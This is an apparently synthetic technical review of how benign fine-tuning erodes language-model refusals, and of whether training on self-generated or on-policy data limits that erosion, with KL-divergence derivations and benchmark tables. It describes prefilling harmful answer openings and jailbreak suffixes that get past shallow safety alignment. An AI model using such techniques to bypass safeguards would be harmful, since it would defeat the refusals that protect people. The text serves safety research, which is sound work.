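# Self-generated and on-policy data as protection against safety loss in supervised fine-tuning

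## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, and what "on-policy" means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Before developers release a chat model, they usually train it to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Other people then often train the released model further on their own data, such as maths problems or conversation summaries. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model gives a chosen answer to a given prompt. SFT can weaken refusals even when the data contains nothing harmful.

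One proposed remedy keeps SFT but trains the model on answers it wrote itself, rather than answers from people or another model. Researchers see comparatively little forgetting in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and they hope to get the same benefit without running RL.

### What SFT does to token probabilities

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the training answer, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$. For one example, SFT minimises

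$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before position $t$. At every position there is one right token, and the loss is high where the model gave that token a low probability. A gradient step pushes the right token's score up by an amount proportional to one minus its current probability, and pushes each other token down in proportion to the probability it had. If the model already gave the right token 95%, the push is small. If it gave 1%, the push is about twenty times as large.

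Training on a summarising task can change how the model opens its reply to a request for malware, because the same weights serve all prompts and no term in the loss guards against such changes. The loss also weights all tokens equally, regardless of their value to the person training the model. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) found that citation strings took up 81% of the loss weight on a legal question-answering benchmark, while the answers themselves took up 5%. They report that shifting this weight between groups of tokens also changes how much safety the model loses, at matched task accuracy.

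### The Alpaca and Dolly results

This line of work began with a finding by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, each for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the providers' usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm.

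For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. These datasets weakened refusal but did not remove it, whereas ten openly harmful training examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8%. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from benign fine-tuning worse. The damage also varied by category, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

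The effect also appears in newer models. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave safety training to a Mistral model and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Safety scores fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and they fell less for the larger models. The team did the safety training itself and used a reward function to score the models, so the result confirms the direction of the effect but does not measure how often a commercially trained model would stop refusing.

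### Safety in the first few tokens

In the best-known explanation, safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, presumably because text that opens as a refusal normally continues as one. They also gave the safety-trained model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

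Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of a response. People who write example refusals do not start them halfway through a harmful answer, such as a recipe for explosives. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for one.

Harmless fine-tuning may weaken refusal through those same opening tokens. Instruction training leaves a chat model very confident in openers like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a task dataset tend to start without one. The first tokens therefore produce unusually large gradients, and Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the resulting updates also affect the openers of refusals. The timing fits this hypothesis, since most of the increase in harmful answers came in the first ten gradient steps. Before training on Samsum, a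 set of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time. The rate rose to 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after the full run of more than 600. When the model was trained on a set of database queries instead, the rate reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

The same paper proposes a modified loss that holds roughly the first five tokens close to the starting model, and it credits most of the safety gain to that loss. This is right for training on harmful examples. But the paper gives too little weight to an appendix result showing that, for harmless data, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warm-up) worked almost as well with the ordinary loss. On Samsum, this reduced harmful answers after training from 23.4% to 3.8% without lowering the task score. The modified loss reached 3.2% with warm-up and 23.1% without it. The size of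 the early steps therefore seems to have mattered more on Samsum than the protection of the early tokens, although on the database queries the modified loss worked without warm-up. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, Google's model in the same experiments, the rate of harmful answers barely changed on any of the harmless sets. But the team trained it at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so it is unclear whether Gemma was more robust or just got a gentler update.

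Safety training can be "shallow" even when the model still recognises harm past the opening of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a simple probe can detect harmfulness from a model's internal state deep into an answer, provided the experimenters insert the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. *DataShield* (2026) finds that benign fine-tuning leaves the perception of harm intact and makes the model more compliant in general. If so, fine-tuning breaks the step from recognising harm to declining, which is compatible with damage to the opening tokens. Depth also varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of an answer. On the paper's scale, the average was 3.3 with a standard preference-training method and 9.0 with a staged curriculum.

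### How researchers count refusals

All these percentages depend on a decision about what counts as refusing, and the common methods go wrong in different ways.

The simplest method is keyword matching, which searches an answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts anything without them as compliance. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. Keyword matching wrongly counts an answer as safe if it apologises and then explains the procedure anyway, and as harmful if it declines in words that aren't on the list. The second error matters here because fine-tuning changes a model's phrasing. A model trained on its own text probably keeps more of its old stock phrases than one trained on other people's, so keyword matching may make training on self-generated text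 look more protective than it is.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests reworded to get round a model's safety training. On a scale from 0 to 1, string matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was negatively correlated with the human ranking (−0.394). Answers from fine-tuned models may not produce errors of that size. AdvBench is also repetitive, with 24 of its 520 prompts asking for bomb-making instructions.

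A trained classifier reads the whole answer instead. *WildGuard* (Han et al., 2024) presents one that judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The paper warns that the classifier sometimes makes mistakes. Its test set, WildGuardTest, includes both plain and adversarial prompts. Researchers also use such classifiers on WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. "Harmful" and "not a refusal" are separate verdicts, since a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless platitudes. Two papers using the same prompts and classifier may therefore report different quantities, if one counts harmful answers and the other counts answers that aren't refusals.

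*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) spreads 440 prompts evenly over 44 categories. An answer counts as compliance if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it opens with a disclaimer. Everything else counts as refusal, including an answer that begins "Sure, here is my response" but contains no such content. Some categories, such as legal advice, cover requests that many developers are happy for a model to answer, so a higher compliance score does not always mean more harm.

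StrongREJECT, the benchmark from Souly and colleagues, has 313 prompts and a graded score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1. A grader model rates the other two terms, and the benchmark rescales those ratings to run from 0 to 1. Incoherent text scores zero, just as a refusal does, so the score is a reasonable measure of how much an attacker gains but a poor guide to whether a model still refuses.

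Safety scores can be especially misleading when fine-tuning has damaged a model's fluency. If the model now produces rambling half-sentences, keyword matching counts the output as harmful because it contains no apology, while StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench score it as safe because it contains no usable content. Neither result shows whether the model's tendency to refuse has changed. Qi and colleagues saw a related effect in 2023, when extra passes over Alpaca did not keep raising the harm rate, probably because overfitting had also made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Evaluations should therefore report a measure of general ability alongside the safety score.

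A safety evaluation also needs to measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) test for this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. They found that training on too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

### Whose text, and how fresh

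In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is the distribution $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ from which it samples answers. Training answers are off-policy if people or another model wrote them, and on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained, as it stands at that step. Each update changes the model slightly, so earlier samples are no longer strictly on-policy. Approximately on-policy data comes from a recent version of the model, such as the one at the start of the current epoch (one pass through the training prompts).

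"Self-generated" is a broader term than "on-policy". Answers sampled once from the starting model are on-policy at the first training step, but become less so as training changes the model. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025), models trained only on answers from their initial version still forgot severely, while regenerating the answers at each epoch reduced forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) ties the difference between SFT and RL to the source of the samples, which is the target data for SFT and the model itself for RL.

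Methods also differ in what the model learns from each position. The SFT loss treats a single token as correct. In distillation, a teacher model supplies probabilities for every possible next token, and the student learns to match them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is the usual reference for doing this on text the student wrote.

The abbreviation SDFT, for self-distillation fine-tuning, is confusing because two unrelated groups used it for different methods. Yang and colleagues' method is answer rewriting, in which the starting model sees each reference answer and writes its own version, and ordinary SFT then trains on the rewritten text. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstration-conditioned self-distillation. The student answers the prompt afresh at every step, and a second copy of the same model, which also sees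 a worked answer, acts as teacher on the student's text. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, which keeps the training target from changing too fast, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the teacher's full distribution as the target, although the published algorithm compares the two models' log-probabilities on the sampled tokens.

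| Method | Who writes the answers | When | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | People or another model | Before training | One token per position |
| Answer rewriting (the 2024 SDFT) | The starting model, with the reference answer in view | Once, before training | One token per position |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, single pass | The starting model; a check removes bad answers | Once, before training | One token per position |
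| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in rounds | A recent version of the model; a check removes bad answers | At the start of each round | One token per position |
| Self-replay | An earlier version of the model | Before the new training | One token per position |
| On-policy distillation | The student | At every step | Teacher's full distribution |
| Demonstration-conditioned self-distillation (the 2026 SDFT) | The student | At every step | Full distribution of the same model shown a worked answer |
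| RL, for comparison | The model in training | At every step | A reward for the answer |

Self-replay fits the table least well. It adds the model's earlier responses to the new training data, regardless of who wrote the answers for the new task, so it can be combined with any of the other methods.

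## Why a model's own samples should move it less

Methods that train a model on self-generated text are based on the expectation that this will change the model less than training on text from other sources. Part of this follows from algebra, but the rest depends on an empirical claim about KL divergence, and researchers disagree about how well that claim holds.

### Unfiltered samples cancel out

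Suppose a model answers a prompt $x$, and SFT then trains it on whatever it wrote, right or wrong. Averaged over all the answers the model might give, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

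The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the weights are, so the pushes cancel.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Answer A is correct and in the model's usual style, and has probability 0.30. Answer B is wrong and has probability 0.69. Answer C is correct but unlike the model's usual style, and has probability 0.01. For simplicity, suppose also that each answer is a single choice with its own score, which SFT changes as it would a token's score. The model samples A 30% of the time, and training on it raises A's score by one minus its probability, or 0.70 units. The other 70% of the time, training on B or C lowers A's score by A's probability, 0.30. The average change in A's score is 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0, and the same calculation gives zero for B and C.

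The gradients cancel only if the samples come from the current model at its own probabilities. Sampling at a lower temperature favours likely answers, so training on those samples makes the model even more confident in those answers. The gradients also cancel only on average, so a single batch still gives the weights a small random push, and these pushes can add up over a long run. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the zero average in its algorithm by subtracting the mean gradient over all samples, which usually makes an update less noisy.

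Saved answers behave differently. The KL divergence of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and it is zero only when the two are identical. Once training has moved the weights, unfiltered answers from the starting model $\pi_0$ have an expected gradient of $-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. They pull the model back toward its old behaviour on those prompts, which is part of the case for self-replay.

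### What a pass/fail filter adds

A model learns no new task from unfiltered samples, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps only the answers that pass a check. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $p_\theta = \sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the pass rate. The average gradient over correct samples is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\middle|\,y\in S\right] = \frac{1}{p_\theta}\sum_{y\in S}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta}{p_\theta} = \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$$

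*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves this identity and compares it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Given $N$ samples, of which $K$ are correct, both methods add up the gradients of the correct ones. REINFORCE divides the sum by $N$ and so follows the gradient of the pass rate, while the filtered average divides by $K$. For one prompt, a step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh samples is therefore a policy-gradient step multiplied by $1/p_\theta$. The step is about three times as large at a pass rate of 31% and a hundred times as large at 1%.

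With many prompts, the direction of the update depends on how many correct answers the engineers keep for each. Keeping one per prompt gives hard prompts the extra weight that the log pass rate implies. If they keep every correct answer, easy prompts supply more examples and the weighting returns to that of plain RL.

In the three-answer example, the filter passes A and C in the ratio 30 to 1. The average update raises A's score by 0.67 and C's by 0.02. It lowers the score of B, the wrong answer, by 0.69, although the model never trains on B as a negative example. If an outsider supplies answer C instead, C rises by 0.99 and B again falls by 0.69, but A, a correct answer that the model already gave, now falls by 0.30.

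*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds a related effect in a simple linear model that outputs one token. Even when every demonstration is correct, fitting its style can shift the boundary the model uses to separate right outputs from wrong ones, which disrupts predictions it learned earlier. In the same model, RL avoids this when gradients are exact and the starting point is symmetric. The model is too simple to show how large the effect would be in a language model.

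The equivalence with RL lasts for one step, after which saved answers are no longer strictly on-policy.

### The nearest model that is always right

One step gives a direction, but a full training run has a destination, and many destinations are equally accurate. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, work out which of them lies closest to the starting model. Suppose a new policy $q$ only ever gives correct answers. Since $\pi_0(y) = p_0\,\pi_0(y\mid S)$ for every correct answer, where $p_0$ is the starting model's pass rate,

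$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)\big) - \log p_0$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $q$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot\mid S)$, the starting model conditioned on being correct. Rejection sampling draws from this distribution. The smallest possible total is therefore $-\log p_0$, in nats when the logarithm is natural.

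| Target for training | A | B | C | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, filtered for correctness | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | ln(1/0.31) = 1.17 nats |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | ln(1/0.30) = 1.20 nats |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | ln(1/0.01) = 4.61 nats |

All three targets score 100%. Going from the first to the last costs another 3.44 nats and buys a change of style.

Whether a teacher's style is unfamiliar depends on the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much broader in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, a smaller model from the teacher's family. Answer C in the example above might similarly have a probability of 0.01 under Gemma and 0.2 under the smaller Qwen model.

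The distance formula also shows the limits of self-generated data. If the starting model passes only 1% of the time, even the nearest always-correct policy is 4.61 nats away, as far as "always C" in the example. Filtering removes unnecessary movement, but the model still has to move far to learn a hard task.

The shift is small only if the model learns the whole distribution of its correct answers, rather than one particular answer. Suppose the model writes a correct answer of 200 tokens, giving each token a probability of 0.8. The probability of that exact text is $0.8^{200}$, so a model that has learned to repeat it every time has a KL divergence of about 45 nats from the original model, even though the original model wrote the text. SFT that makes several passes over a handful of saved answers can push the model toward this kind of memorisation. Sampling fresh answers during training makes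 memorisation harder, because the model rarely sees the same answer twice.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient reaches the nearest always-correct policy if it alternates between filtering the current model's samples and fitting the model to those that remain. The proof assumes that the available policies form a mathematically convenient family, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't. Real training also takes small gradient steps instead of refitting completely. In the example, those steps favour A over C by more than 30 to 1, so the model would drift toward "always A", which is at most 0.03 nats farther from the starting model than the nearest always-correct policy.

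### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues used experiments to test whether a larger KL divergence causes more forgetting, which none of the above shows. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can, each under a wide range of settings. For maths and science, the SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The RL runs on language models used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. The reward was right-or-wrong, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. As RL raised accuracy on a new task, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly flat. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and the losses were sharpest when the new task was maths. The trade-off for SFT looked the same at 3, 7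 and 14 billion parameters.

To find out what predicts the losses, the team used a network small enough to train about 500 times per method. They first trained it to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity. In the parity task, any label with the same parity as the digit is correct, so many different label distributions are perfect. The team then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much clothing accuracy it lost. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, an arbitrary choice among correct labels, like always giving answer C.

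Forgetting followed the same curve in RL and SFT runs when plotted against $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence of the tuned model from the starting model, measured on digit images. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change and 52% to 55% for shifts in internal activations. For the language models, the same kind of fit against KL explained 71%.

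The empirical rule measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the theorem, averaging over the old model's answers instead of the new model's. Strictly, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,q)$ is infinite for any $q$ that never gives answer B, but trained networks keep a little probability on their mistakes. If the model trained on filtered samples still answers B 1% of the time, and the model trained on C gives A and B 1% each, the divergences are 2.56 and 3.90 nats, so the ranking stays the same. In the small network, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

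The team also tested offline data chosen for minimal KL. For each digit, they computed the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's, sampled labels from it, and ran ordinary SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. So in the small network, using offline data did not increase forgetting relative to RL, provided the data came from the right distribution.

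That result seems to conflict with the language-model evidence. The closest perfect labelling is the starting model conditioned on being correct, and single-pass rejection sampling draws from that distribution. By this logic a single pass should move the model least, yet it led to severe forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. The most likely reason is that a few samples don't represent the whole distribution. A network can learn the proportions of a digit's five correct labels from hundreds of images, but a maths problem has a vast number of correct solutions, and a model can learn little about the rest from five saved ones.

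### Own samples or negative examples

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and lowers the probability of answers that fail. Either difference could explain why RL causes less forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions.

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples from the model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
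| Saved text from other models | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce gives a correct answer a weight of one and a wrong answer zero, so it amounts to SFT on the model's fresh correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference-training method that teaches the model to rank a correct answer above a wrong one, behaved much like SFT. The two methods that use fresh samples, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also moved the model less in KL for the same accuracy.

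This is good evidence against negative examples as the cause, although it covers one task and one 3-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about why the samples help, because the rows differ in both who wrote the text and how fresh it is. The single-pass result in *Retaining by Doing*, where the text was the model's own but out of date, suggests that freshness accounts for much of the benefit in language models.

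### Simulations with one and two modes

*Retaining by Doing* approaches the difference between SFT and RL through the two directions of KL. Here the comparison is between the model and the target it is learning. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, the forward direction, which punishes a model for giving low probability to anything in the training data. RL with a penalty for leaving the starting model minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, the reverse direction, which punishes a model for producing what the target avoids. (Shenfeld and colleagues also write of "forward KL", but mean the divergence from the starting model to the tuned one.)

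Conventional wisdom holds that SFT is better for retention because it fits a model by forward KL, which spreads the model out to cover everything in the target. A model fitted by reverse KL tends to settle on a single peak, or mode, and may abandon the others. Chen and colleagues tested this on bell curves along a line. The target had an old mode centred at −3.0 with 75% of the probability and a new mode at 3.5 with the other 25%. They measured forgetting as the model's loss of overlap with the old mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped each run once overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9.

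When the model was a single bell curve near the old mode, reverse KL lost more of that mode (0.70) than forward KL did (0.64), consistent with the conventional view. A single curve can't cover both modes, so it has to leave the old one to reach the new one.

Chen and colleagues then gave the model two curves, one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5, partway to the new mode. Training with forward KL now lost 0.12 of the old mode, while reverse KL lost almost none. Under forward KL, the training samples all came from the new mode, and the model fit them partly by moving probability away from the old one. Under reverse KL, the smaller curve moved to the new mode and the larger one stayed where it was. They argue that a language model is closer to the two-curve case because it already does many things.

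The advantage has limits even in this setting. The smaller curve started 3 units from its destination, and when the team increased that distance to between 4 and 6 units, reverse KL began to forget too. In the two-curve case, the team also ran forward KL at a learning rate of 0.15, because it never learned the new mode at the 0.01 used for reverse KL. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from step size. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) claims that SFT causes language models to forget far less than reported when engineers choose its settings with retention in mind.

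*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* provides proofs for the two-mode case. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability the model gives to the old mode, and suppose it already represents both modes perfectly. If the modes don't overlap and the training data contains only new examples, the SFT loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta) = \log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This loss rises with $\beta$, the share of probability on old behaviour, because any probability placed there is taken from the data. Training therefore drives the old share to zero. Reverse KL, by contrast, keeps the old share, and its disturbance to the old mode's shape shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the modes.

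The comparison is uneven, however, because the reverse-KL target explicitly includes the old behaviour and the SFT data contains none of it. The theorem therefore depends more on whether the target includes the old behaviour than on where the samples come from. In practice, the penalty for moving away from the starting model adds the old behaviour to the target. Shenfeld and colleagues ran GRPO without that penalty and still saw little forgetting, so these proofs don't explain their result.

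### The dispute over the KL rule

In an appendix to *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues checked the KL rule on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They compared RL, SFT on a larger model's answers, and SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. RL had by far the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting on every task, as the rule predicts. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

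Within SFT, models that moved further did not consistently forget more. When Qwen trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its own answers moved it 3.0 nats and the larger model's answers moved it 9.2. But its average score on other tasks fell by 14.0 points with its own answers and 11.9 with the larger model's. Llama also moved less but forgot more with its own answers, moving 39.3 nats and losing 34.6 points, compared with 48.4 nats and 28.9 points with the larger model's. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model that moved further forgot less.

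The correlation of 0.52 is not very damaging in itself, because it assumes a linear relationship and pools tasks with very different scales of divergence. SFT on arithmetic puzzles, for example, produced divergences of around 800 to 1,250. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. The reversals are harder to dismiss because they occur within a single task and model. They also bear directly on self-generated data, because training on a model's own text left it closer to its starting point on the task but harmed it more elsewhere.

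*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the rule on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that were learning facts from documents. On invented news stories, KL divergence correlated positively with loss of instruction-following and maths skills, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.54. On biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so one unusual run could change its sign. The results are therefore better evidence that the rule is unreliable than that it reverses.

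Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) raise a third challenge in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. Their RL version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct forgot less than their SFT version despite having the larger KL divergence. They point to the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. RL preserved about 68% of the heads in the original circuit and SFT about 52%. But they started the RL run from the SFT model, and they measured KL on the benchmarks for old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues make their claim about KL on the new task, so the result is little evidence against it.

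The rule is well supported for the broad contrast between RL on fresh samples and SFT on saved text. It does much worse at ranking different kinds of SFT, which is the comparison needed to choose between self-generated and outside answers. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why a larger shift on a new task should damage old skills.

### Why none of this bounds refusals

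Shenfeld and colleagues' rule needs only prompts from the new task, which they present as an advantage but which leaves a serious gap for safety. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for every prompt, so a KL divergence on maths problems doesn't measure changes in its answers to other prompts. A tuned model could match the starting model exactly on all the maths problems, for a divergence of zero, and still comply with every request for malware. The Gaussian simulations don't cover this case either, because in them old and new behaviour share a single distribution, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A refusal and a maths solution answer different prompts, so their probabilities don't constrain each other in this way.

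They are connected through the shared weights. If training moves the weights by a small step $\eta g$, the log-probability of a refusal $r$ to a harmful prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x')\cdot g$$

*RefusalGuard* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation for the model's hidden state, and treats interference between task gradients and refusal as one possible cause of safety erosion. For fresh, unfiltered samples, the average of $g$ is zero, so the expected first-order change is zero on every prompt, including harmful ones nobody sampled. With filtering, the average of $g$ becomes the gradient of the log pass rate, and the derivation doesn't determine the sign or size of its product with the refusal gradient. The guarantee for harmful prompts therefore holds only in the unfiltered case, where the model learns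 nothing on average.

In practice, a model that moves little on the training task might also move little elsewhere. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training task. On a similarity scale where 1 means unchanged, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT-trained model 0.56. Sabbaghi and colleagues saw safety scores fall as maths training moved their models away from the starting point. Neither finding shows whether a model's own samples protect its refusals, and the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* include no refusal test. Chen and colleagues included two safety sets among their other tasks, but their KL analysis averages them with the rest.

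Refusal may also be more fragile than the skills these studies track. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning most harmed the abilities a model had gained in post-training, the stage after its training on raw text. The correlation between what post-training had added and what fine-tuning removed was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. They measured instruction-following, maths and coding but not safety. Developers add most refusal behaviour at the same stage, so it could well follow the same pattern.

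A large change in safety can also produce only a small divergence. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate on a harmful prompt from 99% to 80%. The model now complies twenty times as often, but the divergence, in the direction the theorem uses, is 0.43 nats. That is well under half of the 1.17 nats needed to reach the nearest always-correct policy on the example task.

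## Rewriting the training answers in the model's own words

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether training a model on its own text preserves its refusals, so they have to count refusals before and after training. Yang and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024 by having the model rewrite the training answers in its own words.

### From reference answer to training answer

The method starts from an ordinary dataset of prompts and reference answers. The starting model receives each prompt with its reference answer and the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." One Alpaca prompt asks for three types of machine learning algorithm, and the reference answer names them in one sentence. Llama-2-7b-chat, the model used in most of the experiments, turned this into an introductory line and a numbered list with a short explanation of each type.

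A check then decides whether to use the rewritten answer. For maths problems, it extracts the final answer from the rewrite and compares it with the reference. If they differ, the original answer goes back into the training set. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reference answer and $\pi_0$ for the starting model,

$$\tilde y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y, \text{instruction}), \qquad \hat y = \begin{cases}\tilde y & \text{if the final answers match}\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

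Ordinary SFT then minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$. The prompt no longer contains the reference answer, so the model has to learn to answer without it. The paper describes a check only for maths, and open-ended datasets such as Alpaca usually have no final answer to compare.

### Refusals after plain and rewritten training

Yang and colleagues mostly trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Their seven datasets were GSM8K, Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA (a small curated set of general prompts), OpenHermes (mostly answers by GPT-4, with refusals removed), MagiCoder (programming) and OpenFunctions (writing function calls).

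The raw safe rate is the share of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions that the model refuses, as measured by keyword matching. The jailbreak safe rate is the same measure with adversarial suffixes, strings of text designed to make a model comply, added to the instructions. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the raw rate and then the jailbreak rate. The last column gives the share of the drop in jailbreak safe rate under plain SFT that rewriting prevents, calculated as (rewriting − plain SFT) / (start − plain SFT).

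| Model and training | Data | Start | Plain SFT | Rewriting | Lost jailbreak safety saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, LoRA | GSM8K | 99.81 / 88.85 | 82.12 / 54.81 | 87.12 / 65.58 | 32% |
| Same | LIMA | 99.81 / 88.85 | 81.35 / 58.08 | 94.42 / 78.08 | 65% |
| Same | Dolly | 99.81 / 88.85 | 81.73 / 26.54 | 97.31 / 72.69 | 74% |
| Same | Alpaca | 99.81 / 88.85 | 86.54 / 52.69 | 96.15 / 86.15 | 93% |
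| Same | OpenHermes | 99.81 / 88.85 | 91.54 / 61.54 | 95.96 / 87.50 | 95% |
| Same | MagiCoder | 99.81 / 88.85 | 96.73 / 83.65 | 97.88 / 88.65 | 96% |
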